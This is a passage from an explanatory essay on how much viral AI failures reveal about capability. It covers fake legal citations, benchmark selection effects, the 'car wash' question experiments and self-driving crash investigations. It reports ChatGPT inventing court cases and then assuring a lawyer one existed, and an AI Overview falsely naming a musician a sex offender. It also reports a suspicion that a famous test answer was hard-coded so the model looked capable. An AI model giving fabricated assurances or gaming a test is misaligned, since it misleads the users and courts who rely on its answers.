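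Schwartz's colleague Peter LoDuca signed the resulting court filing in March 2023 without looking up any of the cases. The fake opinions had docket numbers and the names of real judges. In one of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, a claim about one man's death turns into a claim by another man who was denied boarding on an overbooked flight. Castel, the judge, called its legal analysis "gibberish". An expert would have found it absurd, but Schwartz normally worked in state courts and didn't know this area of law. When he eventually asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, it answered that the case "does indeed exist".

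Schwartz is an imperfect example of an innocent user, though. He looked for the full text of *Varghese*, couldn't find it, and didn't tell the court. Avianca's lawyers wrote in March that they couldn't find most of the cases, and Castel ordered copies in April, but Schwartz and his colleague did not admit until May 25 that ChatGPT had invented them. Castel found that both men had acted in bad faith, and wrote that things would look quite different if they had come clean early on. According to ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K*, the two lawyers and their firm had to pay $5,000 and write to each judge falsely named as an author of the fake opinions.

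So the court sanctioned the lawyers for their conduct as well as for trusting a chatbot. But Schwartz was an actual naive user who began with a real question and used the answers in a real case.

AI Overviews have caused similar trouble. In December 2025, the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac said that a First Nation near Halifax had canceled one of his concerts after an Overview falsely identified him as a sex offender. The First Nation later apologized, and CKOM reports that MacIsaac has sued Google for defamation. The answer wasn't funny or obviously absurd, and readers who didn't know MacIsaac had little reason to doubt it.

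Sarkar accepts that an answer can amuse some people and mislead others when its absurdity is subtle or takes special knowledge to spot, but he leaves such cases for later work. This is a large exception, because people are most likely to act on errors that don't look like errors.

Screenshots are a poor guide to how common those errors are. Google reported in 2024 that it had found content policy violations on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with Overviews, but that figure counts harmful or obscene content, and an Overview can be wrong without containing either. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* describes a more useful test, in which the startup Oumi checked 4,326 searches based on a standard set of factual questions. Overviews were correct 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google upgraded the underlying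 model. The test questions aren't a sample of real searches, but a 9% error rate is far too high for all the errors to be absurd answers like the one about rocks.

### Sarkar's advice to researchers

Sarkar doesn't mind the public and the media enjoying absurd answers, or researchers studying them as a social phenomenon, but he wants researchers to stop citing them as examples of AI failure. He argues that they take up space that could go to real harms, and make those harms seem less serious when the two appear together. They also make the search for faults look like mischief, when researchers have more systematic methods such as red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave.

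This is good advice for someone who wants to show that AI is dangerous. The fake cases in *Mata v. Avianca* are much better evidence of danger than the rock answer, and they are nearly as easy to describe.

The view is less convincing as a general rule. Sarkar says that treating these answers as failures is "simply wrong", but Google did so and used them to find faults. It built better detection of nonsensical questions, limited the use of satire, and cut back on forum posts in answers that might mislead people. A researcher who studies how language models handle satire could reasonably cite the rock answer for the same purpose, as long as they also report how often such errors occur.

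## How much one failure can prove

A screenshot of an absurd answer can be strong evidence that a system lacks an ability, or almost no evidence, depending on how many people tried to get one. The likelihood ratio, which came up earlier in the argument about GPT-3 and nonsense questions, shows why. For a failure, it is

likelihood ratio = probability of the failure if the system is incapable ÷ probability of the failure if it is capable

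Suppose that a capable system gets 2% of easy questions wrong and an incapable one gets 40% wrong. Someone picks an easy question at random, asks it once and gets a wrong answer. An incapable system is 20 times as likely to give a wrong answer as a capable one. A person who started out thinking the system was equally likely to be capable or incapable should now be about 95% sure that it is incapable. A person who had seen enough successes to put the odds at 100 to 1 in favor of capability should still favor it, but only by 5 to 1.

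Now suppose that 100 people each try a different easy question, and the public sees only a wrong answer that one of them posts. The public learns that at least one of the 100 answers was wrong. An incapable system is almost certain to give at least one wrong answer. But a capable system has only a 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 0.13, probability of getting all 100 right, so its probability of failing at least once is about 0.87. The ratio of the two probabilities drops to 1 ÷ 0.87, or about 1.15.

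| People who tried | Capable system fails at least once | Incapable system fails at least once | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 40% | 20 |
| 10 | 18% | 99% | 5.4 |
| 100 | 87% | almost 100% | 1.15 |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 1.00 |

People collect and share only striking failures, whether as jokes or as warnings, and this creates a distortion called a selection effect. Popular chatbots answer far more than 1,000 questions a day, so we can learn almost nothing about them from the mere existence of a wrong answer.

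Marcus and Davis's argument relies on errors that a capable system would make much less than 2% of the time. Such an error can be strong evidence of incapacity even if someone picked it from many tries. If a capable system makes a particular absurd error once in a million questions and an incapable one makes it once in a hundred, an example posted after 100 tries still favors incapacity by more than 6,000 to 1. After a million tries, it favors incapacity by only 1.6 to 1. So the argument requires an estimate of how often capable systems make absurd errors, which a screenshot doesn't provide.

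### What restores the evidence

Reporting the number of attempts solves much of the problem. If all 100 people report their results, each wrong answer multiplies the odds of incapacity by 20, and each right answer multiplies them by 0.60 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.61. Fourteen wrong answers out of 100 leave the odds nearly unchanged, while fifteen favor incapacity by about 25 to 1. One wrong answer and 99 right ones are overwhelming evidence that the system is capable, although the same wrong answer posted alone slightly favored incapacity.

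Marcus and Davis reported how many tests they ran on GPT-3, but Marcus wrote that so few tries could give them only "a pretty good hunch". He also wrote that any particular example might not be repeatable, because GPT-3's answers vary.

Asking the same question again separates flukes from stable errors. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) reports three runs of six models on 300 images, in a task that required following paths and giving a sequence of eight colors. Agreement between runs on which images a model got right ranged from 0.64 to 0.96, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When two runs both failed on an image, they gave the same wrong sequence 42% to 74% of the time, which coincidence can't explain because there are so many possible sequences.

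But even if a model gets a question wrong all 100 times it is asked, that shows very little about the ability behind it, which is also why the calculation above needs 100 different questions. Close variants are more informative. If a model miscounts the r's in "strawberry" but gets "raspberry" and "cranberry" right, the fault is narrow, whereas failure on all three suggests that the model can't reliably count letters.

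### Tests built from failures

Researchers sometimes deliberately build a test from a model's failures, by asking people to write questions while the model answers them and keeping only the ones it gets wrong. Bowman points out that anyone can build such a test against any model that ever makes mistakes, and that the model will score zero on it by construction. Very similar models will also do badly, however capable they are. A person could score zero in the same way. Careful people sometimes disagree with the majority about what a sentence implies, so someone would get 0% on a test made up entirely of the questions on which they disagree.

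Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured how much a milder kind of selection distorts scores. They used a program to remove the questions a chosen model finds easy, then tested 18 models on the rest. On one full set of questions, which asked whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored 80% to 90%. After the researchers filtered the set with the strongest model, none of the same models scored above 45%. Filtering also changed the models' ranking and lowered the score of the model used for filtering especially sharply. People disagree about the answers to a disproportionate number of the remaining questions.

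A well-known test of this kind is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions released in early 2025. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) describes how the organizers, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, rejected questions that leading models could answer. Contributors made over 70,000 attempts, which produced about 13,000 questions that the models failed and human reviewers then checked. On the final set, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1 scored 8.0%. The organizers wrote that the low scores were "partially by design". The University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026) also explains that "the low scores were the point", but someone who read only the headline wouldn't know this.

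The scores weren't exactly zero because models answer inconsistently and sometimes get a question right that they previously got wrong. The organizers therefore warn that small rises from near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

Bowman suggests that anyone who describes a model's failure should state what kind of model it was, whether it is much weaker than the best available models, and whether someone designed the test to trick it or a similar model. Most viral screenshots include none of this information.

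### When a famous error disappears

Selection can also exaggerate improvement. In 2022, Alexander tested a newer version of GPT-3 on the six failures that Marcus and Davis had printed in MIT Technology Review. Four of its answers were reasonable, one was borderline and one was wrong. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, Alexander cited such improvements as evidence that updates would soon fix the flaws of the image generator DALL-E too.

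In *How Not to Test GPT-3*, published in Communications of the ACM, Marcus and Davis objected that retesting only a model's failures can reveal improvement but never deterioration. When they reran their whole list of questions, the share of right answers had risen only from 45% to 50%, though wildly wrong answers had become much less common. The newer version also failed some questions that the older one had passed. For example, when asked how many frogs were on a log after six sat there, two left and three joined, GPT-3 correctly answered seven in 2020 but answered five in 2022.

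A model may also later answer a famous question correctly because its developers patched it, as critics suspected with GPT-3, or because the answer leaked into its training text. On April 28, 2026, ChatGPT's official account announced on X that the chatbot could "at long last" count the r's in "strawberry". According to TechRadar's *ChatGPT just announced it can finally pass the simple … test* (2026), users quickly found that it still failed on "cranberry", which also has three r's. The chatbot counted one r for one user and two for TechRadar's editor.

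Both TechRadar and 9to5Google's *ChatGPT finally knows how many ‘R’s are in ‘strawberry’* raised the possibility that OpenAI had hard-coded the answer. The pattern fits that suspicion but doesn't prove it. People have written much more online about the r's in "strawberry" than about those in "cranberry", so a model could learn the famous answer without anyone hard-coding it. The two outlets also got opposite results when they checked the account's claim that ChatGPT could now handle the car wash question, which shows how little a single try can settle. When TechRadar tried the same question on the chatbot Grok, the answer was correct and described the question as having become "a popular test".

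Test answers that leak into training data can make a model seem to have a new ability. The Stanford professor Michal Kosinski found that GPT-3 passed classic tests of whether a child understands that other people can have false beliefs. Marcus and Davis replied that scientific articles had cited the two papers that introduced the tests more than 11,000 times, and that at least seven Wikipedia articles discuss the experiments. In a new version of the test, in which someone had moved a woman's bookmark, ChatGPT didn't work out that she would expect to find it where she had left it.

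Rewording a question is an easy way to check whether a model has memorized the answer. The LessWrong post *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* reported that the newer model could answer Marcus's old prompts, and readers argued about whether it had seen them in training. One commenter changed a couple of the prompts, and GPT-4 did just as well. That counts against the simplest kind of memorization, although a couple of prompts is a very small sample.

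A puzzle's fame can cause models to fail as well as succeed. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) found that when someone alters a well-known puzzle, models more often than not stick to the reasoning that solved the original. This is good evidence that they are relying on memory, but weaker evidence that they couldn't have solved the altered puzzle if they had never seen the original.

### Humanity's First Exam

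In November 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind and Google published a test that counts attempts, repeats questions and includes variants. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, started with elementary AI errors that people had shared on X and Reddit, and wrote new questions of similar kinds. Each question had to meet three criteria:

- Simplicity: the task and the failure are easy to explain.
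- Relatability: people can solve it with common sense or perception, without special knowledge.
- Shock value: a failure by a leading model would look absurd given what else the model can do.

Failures on these questions come close to the definition of a vivid failure. One question shows some coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front aren't steaming. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

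At least one of five models also had to fail each question at least once in four tries. The researchers wrote variants that changed names, order or layout but required the same skill, and kept those that at least one of seven models failed. They then removed questions that people found hard or that reviewers found ambiguous, which left 544 prompts in 136 families of four. They gave each prompt to 18 models six times, without tools such as search or code. To limit leaks, they kept 432 of the prompts private.

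The top five models got 96% to 98% of answers right on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it answered each of the four prompts in a family four times. By this measure, the top five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The weakest of the 18 models, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, got 68.7% right on a single try but would get all 16 right an estimated 18.6% of the time.

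Gemini 4 Carbon got 95.6% of single answers right, and it got all four answers to a prompt right 93.8% of the time. Any model that makes mistakes would score lower on the second, stricter measure, but the size of the drop shows whether the mistakes are concentrated on a few prompts or spread across many.

- If all 16 answers were independent, it would get them all right 0.956¹⁶ ≈ 49% of the time.
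- If only the four prompts were independent of each other, it would do so 0.938⁴ ≈ 77% of the time.
- The actual figure was 80.5%.

Carbon's errors cluster strongly on particular prompts but only slightly in particular families. Other models show the same pattern. Among the top 12, the correlation between failures within a family was only 0.09 to 0.20, where 1 means that a model always passed or failed all four prompts. In 61% to 85% of the families where one of these models made any error, it failed on just one prompt and got the other three right on all six tries.

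One absurd error is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. If a model miscounted the mugs because it couldn't count objects in pictures, it should usually miscount them in a slightly different picture too. Even a perfectly reproducible error can mislead. GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.8% of prompts right on one try and 97.9% when allowed four tries at each, so nearly all of its errors came from prompts that it almost always got wrong. Those failures were easy to reproduce, but they would have been a poor guide to its answers on variants of the same prompts.

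Different models often failed on the same prompt, so the failures weren't random either. In families where at least three models failed, the prompt with the most failures accounted for an average of 61% of the wrong answers, compared with 43% if each model's failures had fallen on a random prompt. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, and 78 of the 108 answers to it were wrong. The other three prompts together produced 11 wrong answers.

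Reviewers had checked that family for ambiguity, so the variant probably contains a real difficulty that the other three lack. The models may share a weakness because their training is similar, just as image classifiers trained on similar photographs often share adversarial examples. If so, the failure is evidence of a real weakness, but one narrower than an inability to reason about space. The failures of 15 models on one prompt would also be much weaker evidence than 15 independent failures. People who look for a question that stumps every chatbot tend to find unusual prompts like this one.

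Kelly and colleagues conclude that a lack of underlying capability rarely explains leading models' failures, because the top models got at least one answer right in nearly every family. But one right answer, like one viral failure, is weak evidence about what a model can do. A model with only a 25% chance of getting each answer right would get at least one of 16 right 99% of the time. About half of the shortfall on the strict measure also came from prompts that a model got wrong all six times, which doesn't look like inconsistent use of an ability it has.

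More reasoning helped with some kinds of question and hardly at all with others. When Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high effort, its strict score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on math and symbol tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision. An AI model classified 73% of the wrong answers as errors of visual perception and 40% of failures as near misses, such as a count that was off by one. Many of the errors were therefore less absurd than the phrase "shock value" suggests.

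The researchers chose the questions to expose failures, so the top models' error rates of 2% to 4% are probably higher than their error rates on everyday easy questions. But 16 of the 18 models came out after the questions were finished, so their own failures couldn't have influenced which questions were chosen. Comparisons with older models are less fair. GPT-5.5, which got 84.5% right on a single try, was one of the models whose failures could qualify a question for the test. Some of the gap between its score and Astra's may therefore be the same illusion of progress that Marcus and Davis found in Alexander's retest.

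### Whether people make such errors

People make mistakes on these questions too. Kelly and colleagues had four people answer each original question with pen and paper but no calculator, search engine or AI. On the 136 original questions in the final test, individuals answered correctly 90.8% of the time, and reviewers attributed every wrong answer to human error rather than a flaw in the question. This figure overstates people's accuracy, because the researchers kept a question only if at least three of the four people had solved it. On all 315 candidate questions, people were right 80.3% of the time.

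Some of the errors people made would have looked terrible in a screenshot. Three of four people named a real treaty when asked about an event that had never happened, much as GPT-3 gave a date for moving the Golden Gate Bridge across Egypt. Three of four also left out or added a letter when asked to list the capital letters in a sentence, but nobody would conclude from this that they didn't know what a capital letter was.

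This weakens the premise that anyone who understood the subject would avoid the error. If people who understand such questions get about 9% of them wrong, and a system without understanding gets 31% wrong, the error rate of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, then a wrong answer to a randomly chosen question is only about three times as likely from the system as from those people.

Different tasks are hard for people and models. Across 19 kinds of question, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, where −1 would mean the two rankings were exactly reversed. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Models had some of their lowest scores on counting objects and reading text in images, which were among the easiest tasks for people. Miscounting a row of mugs seems like strong evidence against a model because people rarely make that mistake, but the logic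 problems that models solve don't require counting mugs.

Kelly and colleagues warn that only the order of the categories can be compared between people and models, not the scores. The human figures by category come from all 315 candidate questions, while the models' come from the 136 that were kept, and the researchers had written all the candidates to make models fail. Nobody tested people on the variants or asked the same person a question repeatedly, so there is no human score for getting all 16 answers right. People may also have made slips that have little to do with understanding because they worked without a calculator or copy-and-paste, though the models had no tools either.

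Other comparisons are based on even less evidence. On SimpleBench, a test of everyday reasoning and trick questions, the human score is 83.7% and the best model, Claude Fable, scores 81.9%. The human score comes from only nine people, and a different nine could easily have scored below the model.

Even within Humanity's First Exam, how easy a question was for people did not predict how well models did on it. Models correctly answered 89% of the original questions that all four people had solved and 93% of those that one person had missed.

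## The car wash question of 2026

On February 15, 2026, a Mastodon user named Kévin told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car at a car wash 50 meters away and asked whether to walk or drive. ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Mistral all recommended walking, which would have left the car at home. The post soon reached the forum Hacker News. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) reports that it drew 943 comments there. IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge* describes two camps on social media. Skeptics took the answers as confirmation that AI isn't very intelligent ("Forget the Turing test if an LLM can't pass the car wash test"), while AI's defenders blamed the question ("Stupid and unclear example").

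Most viral failures never get past this kind of argument. Within months, though, researchers had turned the car wash question into controlled experiments.

### Opper's test

Four days after the post, the company Opper published a larger test, described in Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*. Opper gave each model the same question, a forced choice between "walk" and "drive", and space to explain its reasoning. In a single run, 11 of the 53 models chose "drive". When Opper ran each model ten more times, only five chose "drive" every time: Claude Opus 4.6, Grok-4, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. Thirty-three never chose it.

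Some of the models' reasoning was strange. Perplexity's Sonar chose "drive" in the single run, arguing that producing food to replace the calories burned by walking pollutes more than driving 50 meters. It made the same argument in the next ten runs but chose "walk" every time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 noted that driving might make sense if the car had to go through an automatic wash, but still recommended walking.

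Chris Hay, a scientist at IBM, thought the models that failed were mostly small ones or ones with "thinking" switched off. Opper's results only partly support this. Grok-4-1 was right eight times out of ten with reasoning and never without it. But Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small and fairly old model, was always right, while GPT-5.2 was always wrong.

Opper sells access to AI models, and Wunderlich's article ends by recommending "context engineering", which Opper's product offers, to make models more reliable. The company therefore benefits if models look unreliable on their own. Its list of "leading" models includes old and small ones such as GPT-4o and GPT-5-nano, and counts Gemini 2.5 Pro and its European version separately, so the share of models that failed is a poor guide to how well the best models of the time performed. However, Opper published the data from every run, and later studies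 found the same kind of error.

### What the human score can show

Many people objected that humans would fail the question too, so Opper had another company, Rapidata, ask 10,000 people. Of those, 71.5% answered "drive", about the same as GPT-5's seven out of ten. Wunderlich had expected people to do much better.

It doesn't follow that 28.5% of people would set off for a car wash without their car. Wunderlich describes the participants as having "two buttons and no time to think". Suppose that a share g of them tapped a button at random and everyone else answered correctly. Half of the random taps would still land on "drive", so

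1 − g/2 = 0.715

and g is 0.57. The score would be the same if 57% of participants had ignored the question and everyone who read it had gotten it right. It would also be the same if everyone had read it carefully and 28.5% had preferred to walk. The participants only tapped a button, so they left no reasoning that could separate these possibilities.

The question is also somewhat ambiguous because it omits the car's location. A reader might assume the car is already at the car wash, or that the trip is to buy soap. This could excuse some of the people who chose walking, but it excuses the models less, because they mostly justified walking by the short distance and the fuel saved.

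The human score is still a reason not to read too much into one answer. If hurried people who know how car washes work choose "walk" 28.5% of the time, even a system that always chose it would be only 3.5 times as likely as one of them to give that answer.

### Grasping the constraint or playing it safe

A correct answer can be ambiguous too. A model might choose "drive" because the car has to be at the car wash, or because it defaults to driving as the safe option. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separated these explanations by removing the requirement. If the user is only going to buy a gift card, a model that grasps the requirement should switch to "walk", while a merely cautious model will still choose "drive".

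They wrote 100 such minimal pairs about everyday choices. In one, changing "couch" to "lamp" makes the object light enough to carry. At least four of five human raters had to agree on the best choice in each version, and the researchers fixed the pairs before showing them to any model. They then gave each version to ten models seven times and calculated

selectivity = rate of the constrained choice when it is needed − rate when it is not

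Selectivity is how often a model makes the constrained choice when it is needed, minus how often it does so when it isn't. The constrained choice is the one that the hidden requirement would force, such as driving. A model that always chooses driving scores 1.00 − 1.00 = 0, the same as one that always chooses walking. Claude Opus 4.6 made the constrained choice every time it was needed but also 18% of the time when it wasn't, so its selectivity was 1.00 − 0.18 = 0.82.

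| | Constrained choice when needed | Constrained choice when not needed | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.3% | 11.7% | 0.88 |
| Human raters | 96.5% | 9.8% | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96.4% | 12.1% | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18.4% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.6% | 30.6% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80.4% | 39.4% | 0.41 |

Opus ranked first of the ten models on the ordinary questions but only fourth on selectivity. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored slightly higher than the human raters, but their score falls easily within its margin of error (0.82 to 0.92). The comparison also favors the raters, because their own ratings determined which pairs stayed in the test.

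(The car wash itself may not have survived this process. Among the rejected scenarios is the one with the number that the researchers' earlier test had given to its car wash question. The recorded reason is only that it failed validation after a rewrite.)

All ten models made the constrained choice when it wasn't needed more often than they missed it when it was. Some of this caution may be sensible, since driving to pick up a gift card wastes less time than walking to a car wash without a car. But it also makes models look more capable than they are on a test of only questions like Kévin's.

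The models did have particular trouble with questions like his, in which an object has to be at the destination. They made the constrained choice 73% of the time on these, compared with 92% to nearly 100% on other kinds. GPT-5.4 made it only 47% of the time, while Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro got every question right. Asked whether to walk across the street to have new tires put on a car, the models chose to drive 46% of the time on average.

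### Changing the distance

Li and colleagues also varied the distance to the car wash from 10 meters to 100 kilometers. They used seven models whose internal probabilities they could read directly, and measured each model's preference as

s = log P(walk) − log P(drive)

A positive score s means the answer favors walking. For comparison, the same models were asked about going to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is close. If the need for the car determined the answer, s would be negative for the car wash at every distance.

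Each model's car wash scores rose and fell with distance much as its coffee shop scores did, but were lower. At 10 meters, Qwen3-32B favored walking to the coffee shop by about 4,400 to 1 and walking to the car wash by about 130 to 1. The purpose of the trip cut the odds by a factor of more than 30 but did not reverse them. The model still favored walking when the car wash was a kilometer away.

GPT-OSS-120B favored driving on all six wordings of the car wash question, but it favored walking to a coffee shop 10 meters away by only about 2.5 to 1, so a modest effect from the constraint was enough to tip it toward driving. If the seven models had been tested only on Kévin's question, GPT-OSS-120B would have looked like the only one that understood it.

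The researchers made the models answer without writing out any reasoning, so these scores reflect their immediate responses. As with the auxiliary factors discussed earlier, a model might do better if it could write out its reasoning first. Li and colleagues also didn't run the distance test on people, who might be more tempted to walk when the car wash is next door.

### Prompts that fix the answer

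Jo got Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer correctly in most trials by adding instructions. With no instructions, it recommended walking in all 20 trials. When it had to describe the situation and the task before choosing an action, it recommended driving in 17 of 20. Telling it where the car was parked helped much less, producing 6 correct answers in 20. When Jo asked the uninstructed model how the car would get washed if the user walked, it changed its answer 95% of the time, though that question strongly hints at the answer.

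A follow-up paper, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), found that the improvement depended on the rest of the prompt. With the short instructions, the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right in 100 of 100 trials. With the same instructions inside the much longer prompt of an interview-coaching product, it was right 0% or 30% of the time, depending on the user profile. Jo blames other instructions that pushed the model to give its conclusion first. One reply began "Short answer: Walk." and then correctly reasoned that the car had to be at the car wash.

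Jo didn't test a question where "walk" was the right answer, so the scores alone can't show whether the instructions improved the model's reasoning or just made it favor driving. The model's descriptions of the task suggest better reasoning. In all 17 successes, it described the task as getting the car to the car wash, and in the three failures it described getting the person there.

But similar prompts did little in Li and colleagues' paired test. They tried three on each of four models, and only one of the 12 combinations clearly raised selectivity, by 0.04. In another prompt, they asked models to imagine that an important resource was missing, which lowered DeepSeek R1's selectivity from 0.84 to 0.53. The model still made the constrained choice when it was needed, but also made it much more often when it wasn't.

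### Salience bias

In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (July 2026), Wu, Xue and colleagues tested whether models make this kind of mistake more widely. They call it salience bias, meaning that prominent details, especially numbers, draw a model into calculations while it overlooks something the task requires. They wrote 1,145 requests that can't work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or preventing yesterday's rain by buying umbrellas today, and added figures to prompt planning. A model passed if it identified the problem and declined to carry out the task.

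Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models in Wu and colleagues' test, passing 54.8% of the time. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which had matched people in Li and colleagues' test, passed only 14.4% of the time. Li and colleagues had models choose between two options, which is easier than objecting to a request that offers no such choice. Wu and colleagues also selected requests that had made a strong model fail, so their scores don't show how often models make such errors in ordinary use.

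Models often noticed the problem but went ahead with the request anyway, as GLM-5.1 did on 44% of the requests. Wu and colleagues took such responses from four models and asked the models about the relevant fact without the surrounding task. The models correctly identified the problem in over 90% of these cases, and the researchers concluded that salience bias suppresses knowledge rather than reflecting a lack of it. But they ran this check only on cases in which the model had already noticed the problem, so it was likely to have the knowledge. DeepSeek V4 Pro raised no objection on 52% of the requests, and the check doesn't establish whether it had the knowledge in those cases.

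Wu and colleagues also raised scores by telling models to check whether a task was feasible. But their test includes no matching feasible tasks, so a model could score higher just by calling more tasks infeasible.

### Newer models

By mid-2026, new models usually but not always answered the original question correctly. Opper runs a website where people can put questions to several models at once. In Opper's *I want to wash my car*, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3 chose to drive, while GPT-5.5 chose to walk. In its *I need to wash my car*, GPT-5.5 chose to drive and Grok 4.3 chose to walk. Claude Fable 5 also chose to drive and called the question "a fun little logic trap". When Opper offered a choice between walking and "take my car", all six models tested chose the car.

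Publicity may account for some of the improvement. Marina Danilevsky, another IBM scientist, said that the example no longer worked because models had learned it from Reddit. The answers from GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 show that she exaggerated.

These polls came before GPT-6, but researchers have tested newer models on harder problems with hidden constraints. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) uses paired problems, as Li and colleagues did. GPT-6 Astra rejected all nine impossible problems and none of their nine solvable counterparts. *FDE-Gym* (2026) asks AI agents to build working systems. GPT-6 Astra and two Claude 5.5 models scored 0.73 to 0.82 when they were given the constraints and 0.39 to 0.62 when they had to find them. The drop shows that overlooked requirements remain a problem in realistic work, though people would presumably do worse without the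 constraints too.

### What the joke got right and what it missed

The skeptics were right that the error extended beyond one prompt. Models also recommended walking to gas stations and tire shops, and many did so repeatedly. If understanding means reliable, flexible performance, most of the models Opper tested didn't understand this kind of errand. That is a much narrower failing than a lack of intelligence, since the models in Li and colleagues' test handled most other hidden constraints well.

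The car wash joke left out the more common error, which was assuming a constraint that didn't exist, such as needing the car to buy a gift card at the car wash. Nobody had a reason to share screenshots of chatbots recommending driving for that errand, because they were dull. The joke also made "drive" look like proof of understanding, when a model could give that answer by default.

These results are weak evidence of whether models grasp what words refer to. Whether models have an internal model of the situation is harder to settle. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) describes probes trained on the internal activity of two models. The probes were 94.5% accurate in Qwen3-14B and 88% accurate in GPT-OSS-20B at detecting whether a hidden constraint applied, but what they detected was only weakly related to the models' answers. The paper concludes that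 the models had the knowledge and failed to use it. However, the probes may have picked up differences in wording, since a prompt about washing a car uses different words from one about buying a gift card.

They also copied internal activity from a prompt that stated the constraint into one that left it unstated. This pushed Qwen3-14B strongly toward the right answer and had almost no effect on GPT-OSS-20B. So Qwen3-14B could use the constraint once it was supplied, but the experiment doesn't show that the model had inferred it on its own, because the copied activity came from a prompt that stated it.

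## Crashes of self-driving cars

Nobody can rerun a crash with one detail changed, as researchers did with the car wash question, but investigators can use the car's log of what its software detected and how it responded, which a screenshot doesn't show. For three famous crashes, these logs help distinguish what the software detected from what its designers wanted it to do and from what people did.

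### The Tesla in Florida, 2016

On May 7, 2016, Joshua Brown was in a Tesla Model S near Williston, Florida, with Autopilot switched on. Autopilot keeps a car in its lane at a set speed and slows it behind slower vehicles, but the driver still has to watch the road. An oncoming truck turned left across the highway, and neither Brown nor the car braked. The Tesla hit the trailer at 74 mph and passed underneath it, which sheared off the roof and killed Brown.

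The NTSB's investigation report, *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), found no sign in the data that the software had detected the truck. The only images recovered from the car's camera came from an earlier, unrelated event, so nobody knows what the camera captured at the time of the crash.

Tesla had designed the automatic brakes to keep the car from hitting the back of a vehicle ahead, not to react to one crossing its path. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) asked a dozen manufacturers, and none had designed automatic brakes for crossing traffic in cars up to the 2016 model year. In track tests, the Tesla avoided most rear-end collisions, but neither it nor a comparable Mercedes responded effectively to crossing vehicles.

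Brown could have had up to 10 seconds to see the truck, but he was relying on Autopilot, which had detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds in the 37 minutes it was on. The owner's manual said to use automatic steering only on limited-access highways, but the software let him use it on this road, which wasn't one. The NTSB named the truck driver's failure to yield and Brown's inattention as the probable cause. It also faulted a design that let Brown stop paying attention for so long.

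The Tesla's failure to recognize the crossing truck is weak evidence about whether machines can recognize one, because nobody had built this car to do so.

### The Uber test car in Arizona, 2018

Uber's car was supposed to drive itself, with a human operator as a backup. It detected Elaine Herzberg 5.6 seconds before hitting her, whereas she appears in the dashboard video only about 2 seconds before impact. (The street was brighter than the video suggests.) The NTSB reconstructed what the software made of her:

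| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
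| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path from its type and its previous positions. It treated vehicles and bicycles as continuing along their lane and unknown objects as stationary. Whenever an object's classification changed, the software discarded its previous positions. It therefore tracked Herzberg for more than four seconds without identifying her as a single object moving steadily across the road. Uber's design also made no allowance for jaywalkers. The software could sometimes predict that a pedestrian would cross between intersections, but only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

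The car had room to stop. It was about 243 feet from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the crash, and it needed roughly 140 feet to stop under Uber's own limits on how hard and how suddenly it could brake. It didn't brake for the pedestrian because, until 1.5 seconds before impact, every path it predicted for her missed the car. Even then, it planned to steer around her.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact and then suppressed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do. Uber was worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, and expected the operator to step in, but the software gave the operator no warning during that second. It was already too late to avoid the collision within Uber's braking limits. Uber had designed the software to respond to that situation by sounding an alarm and slowing the car gradually, not by braking hard to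 make the impact less severe. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

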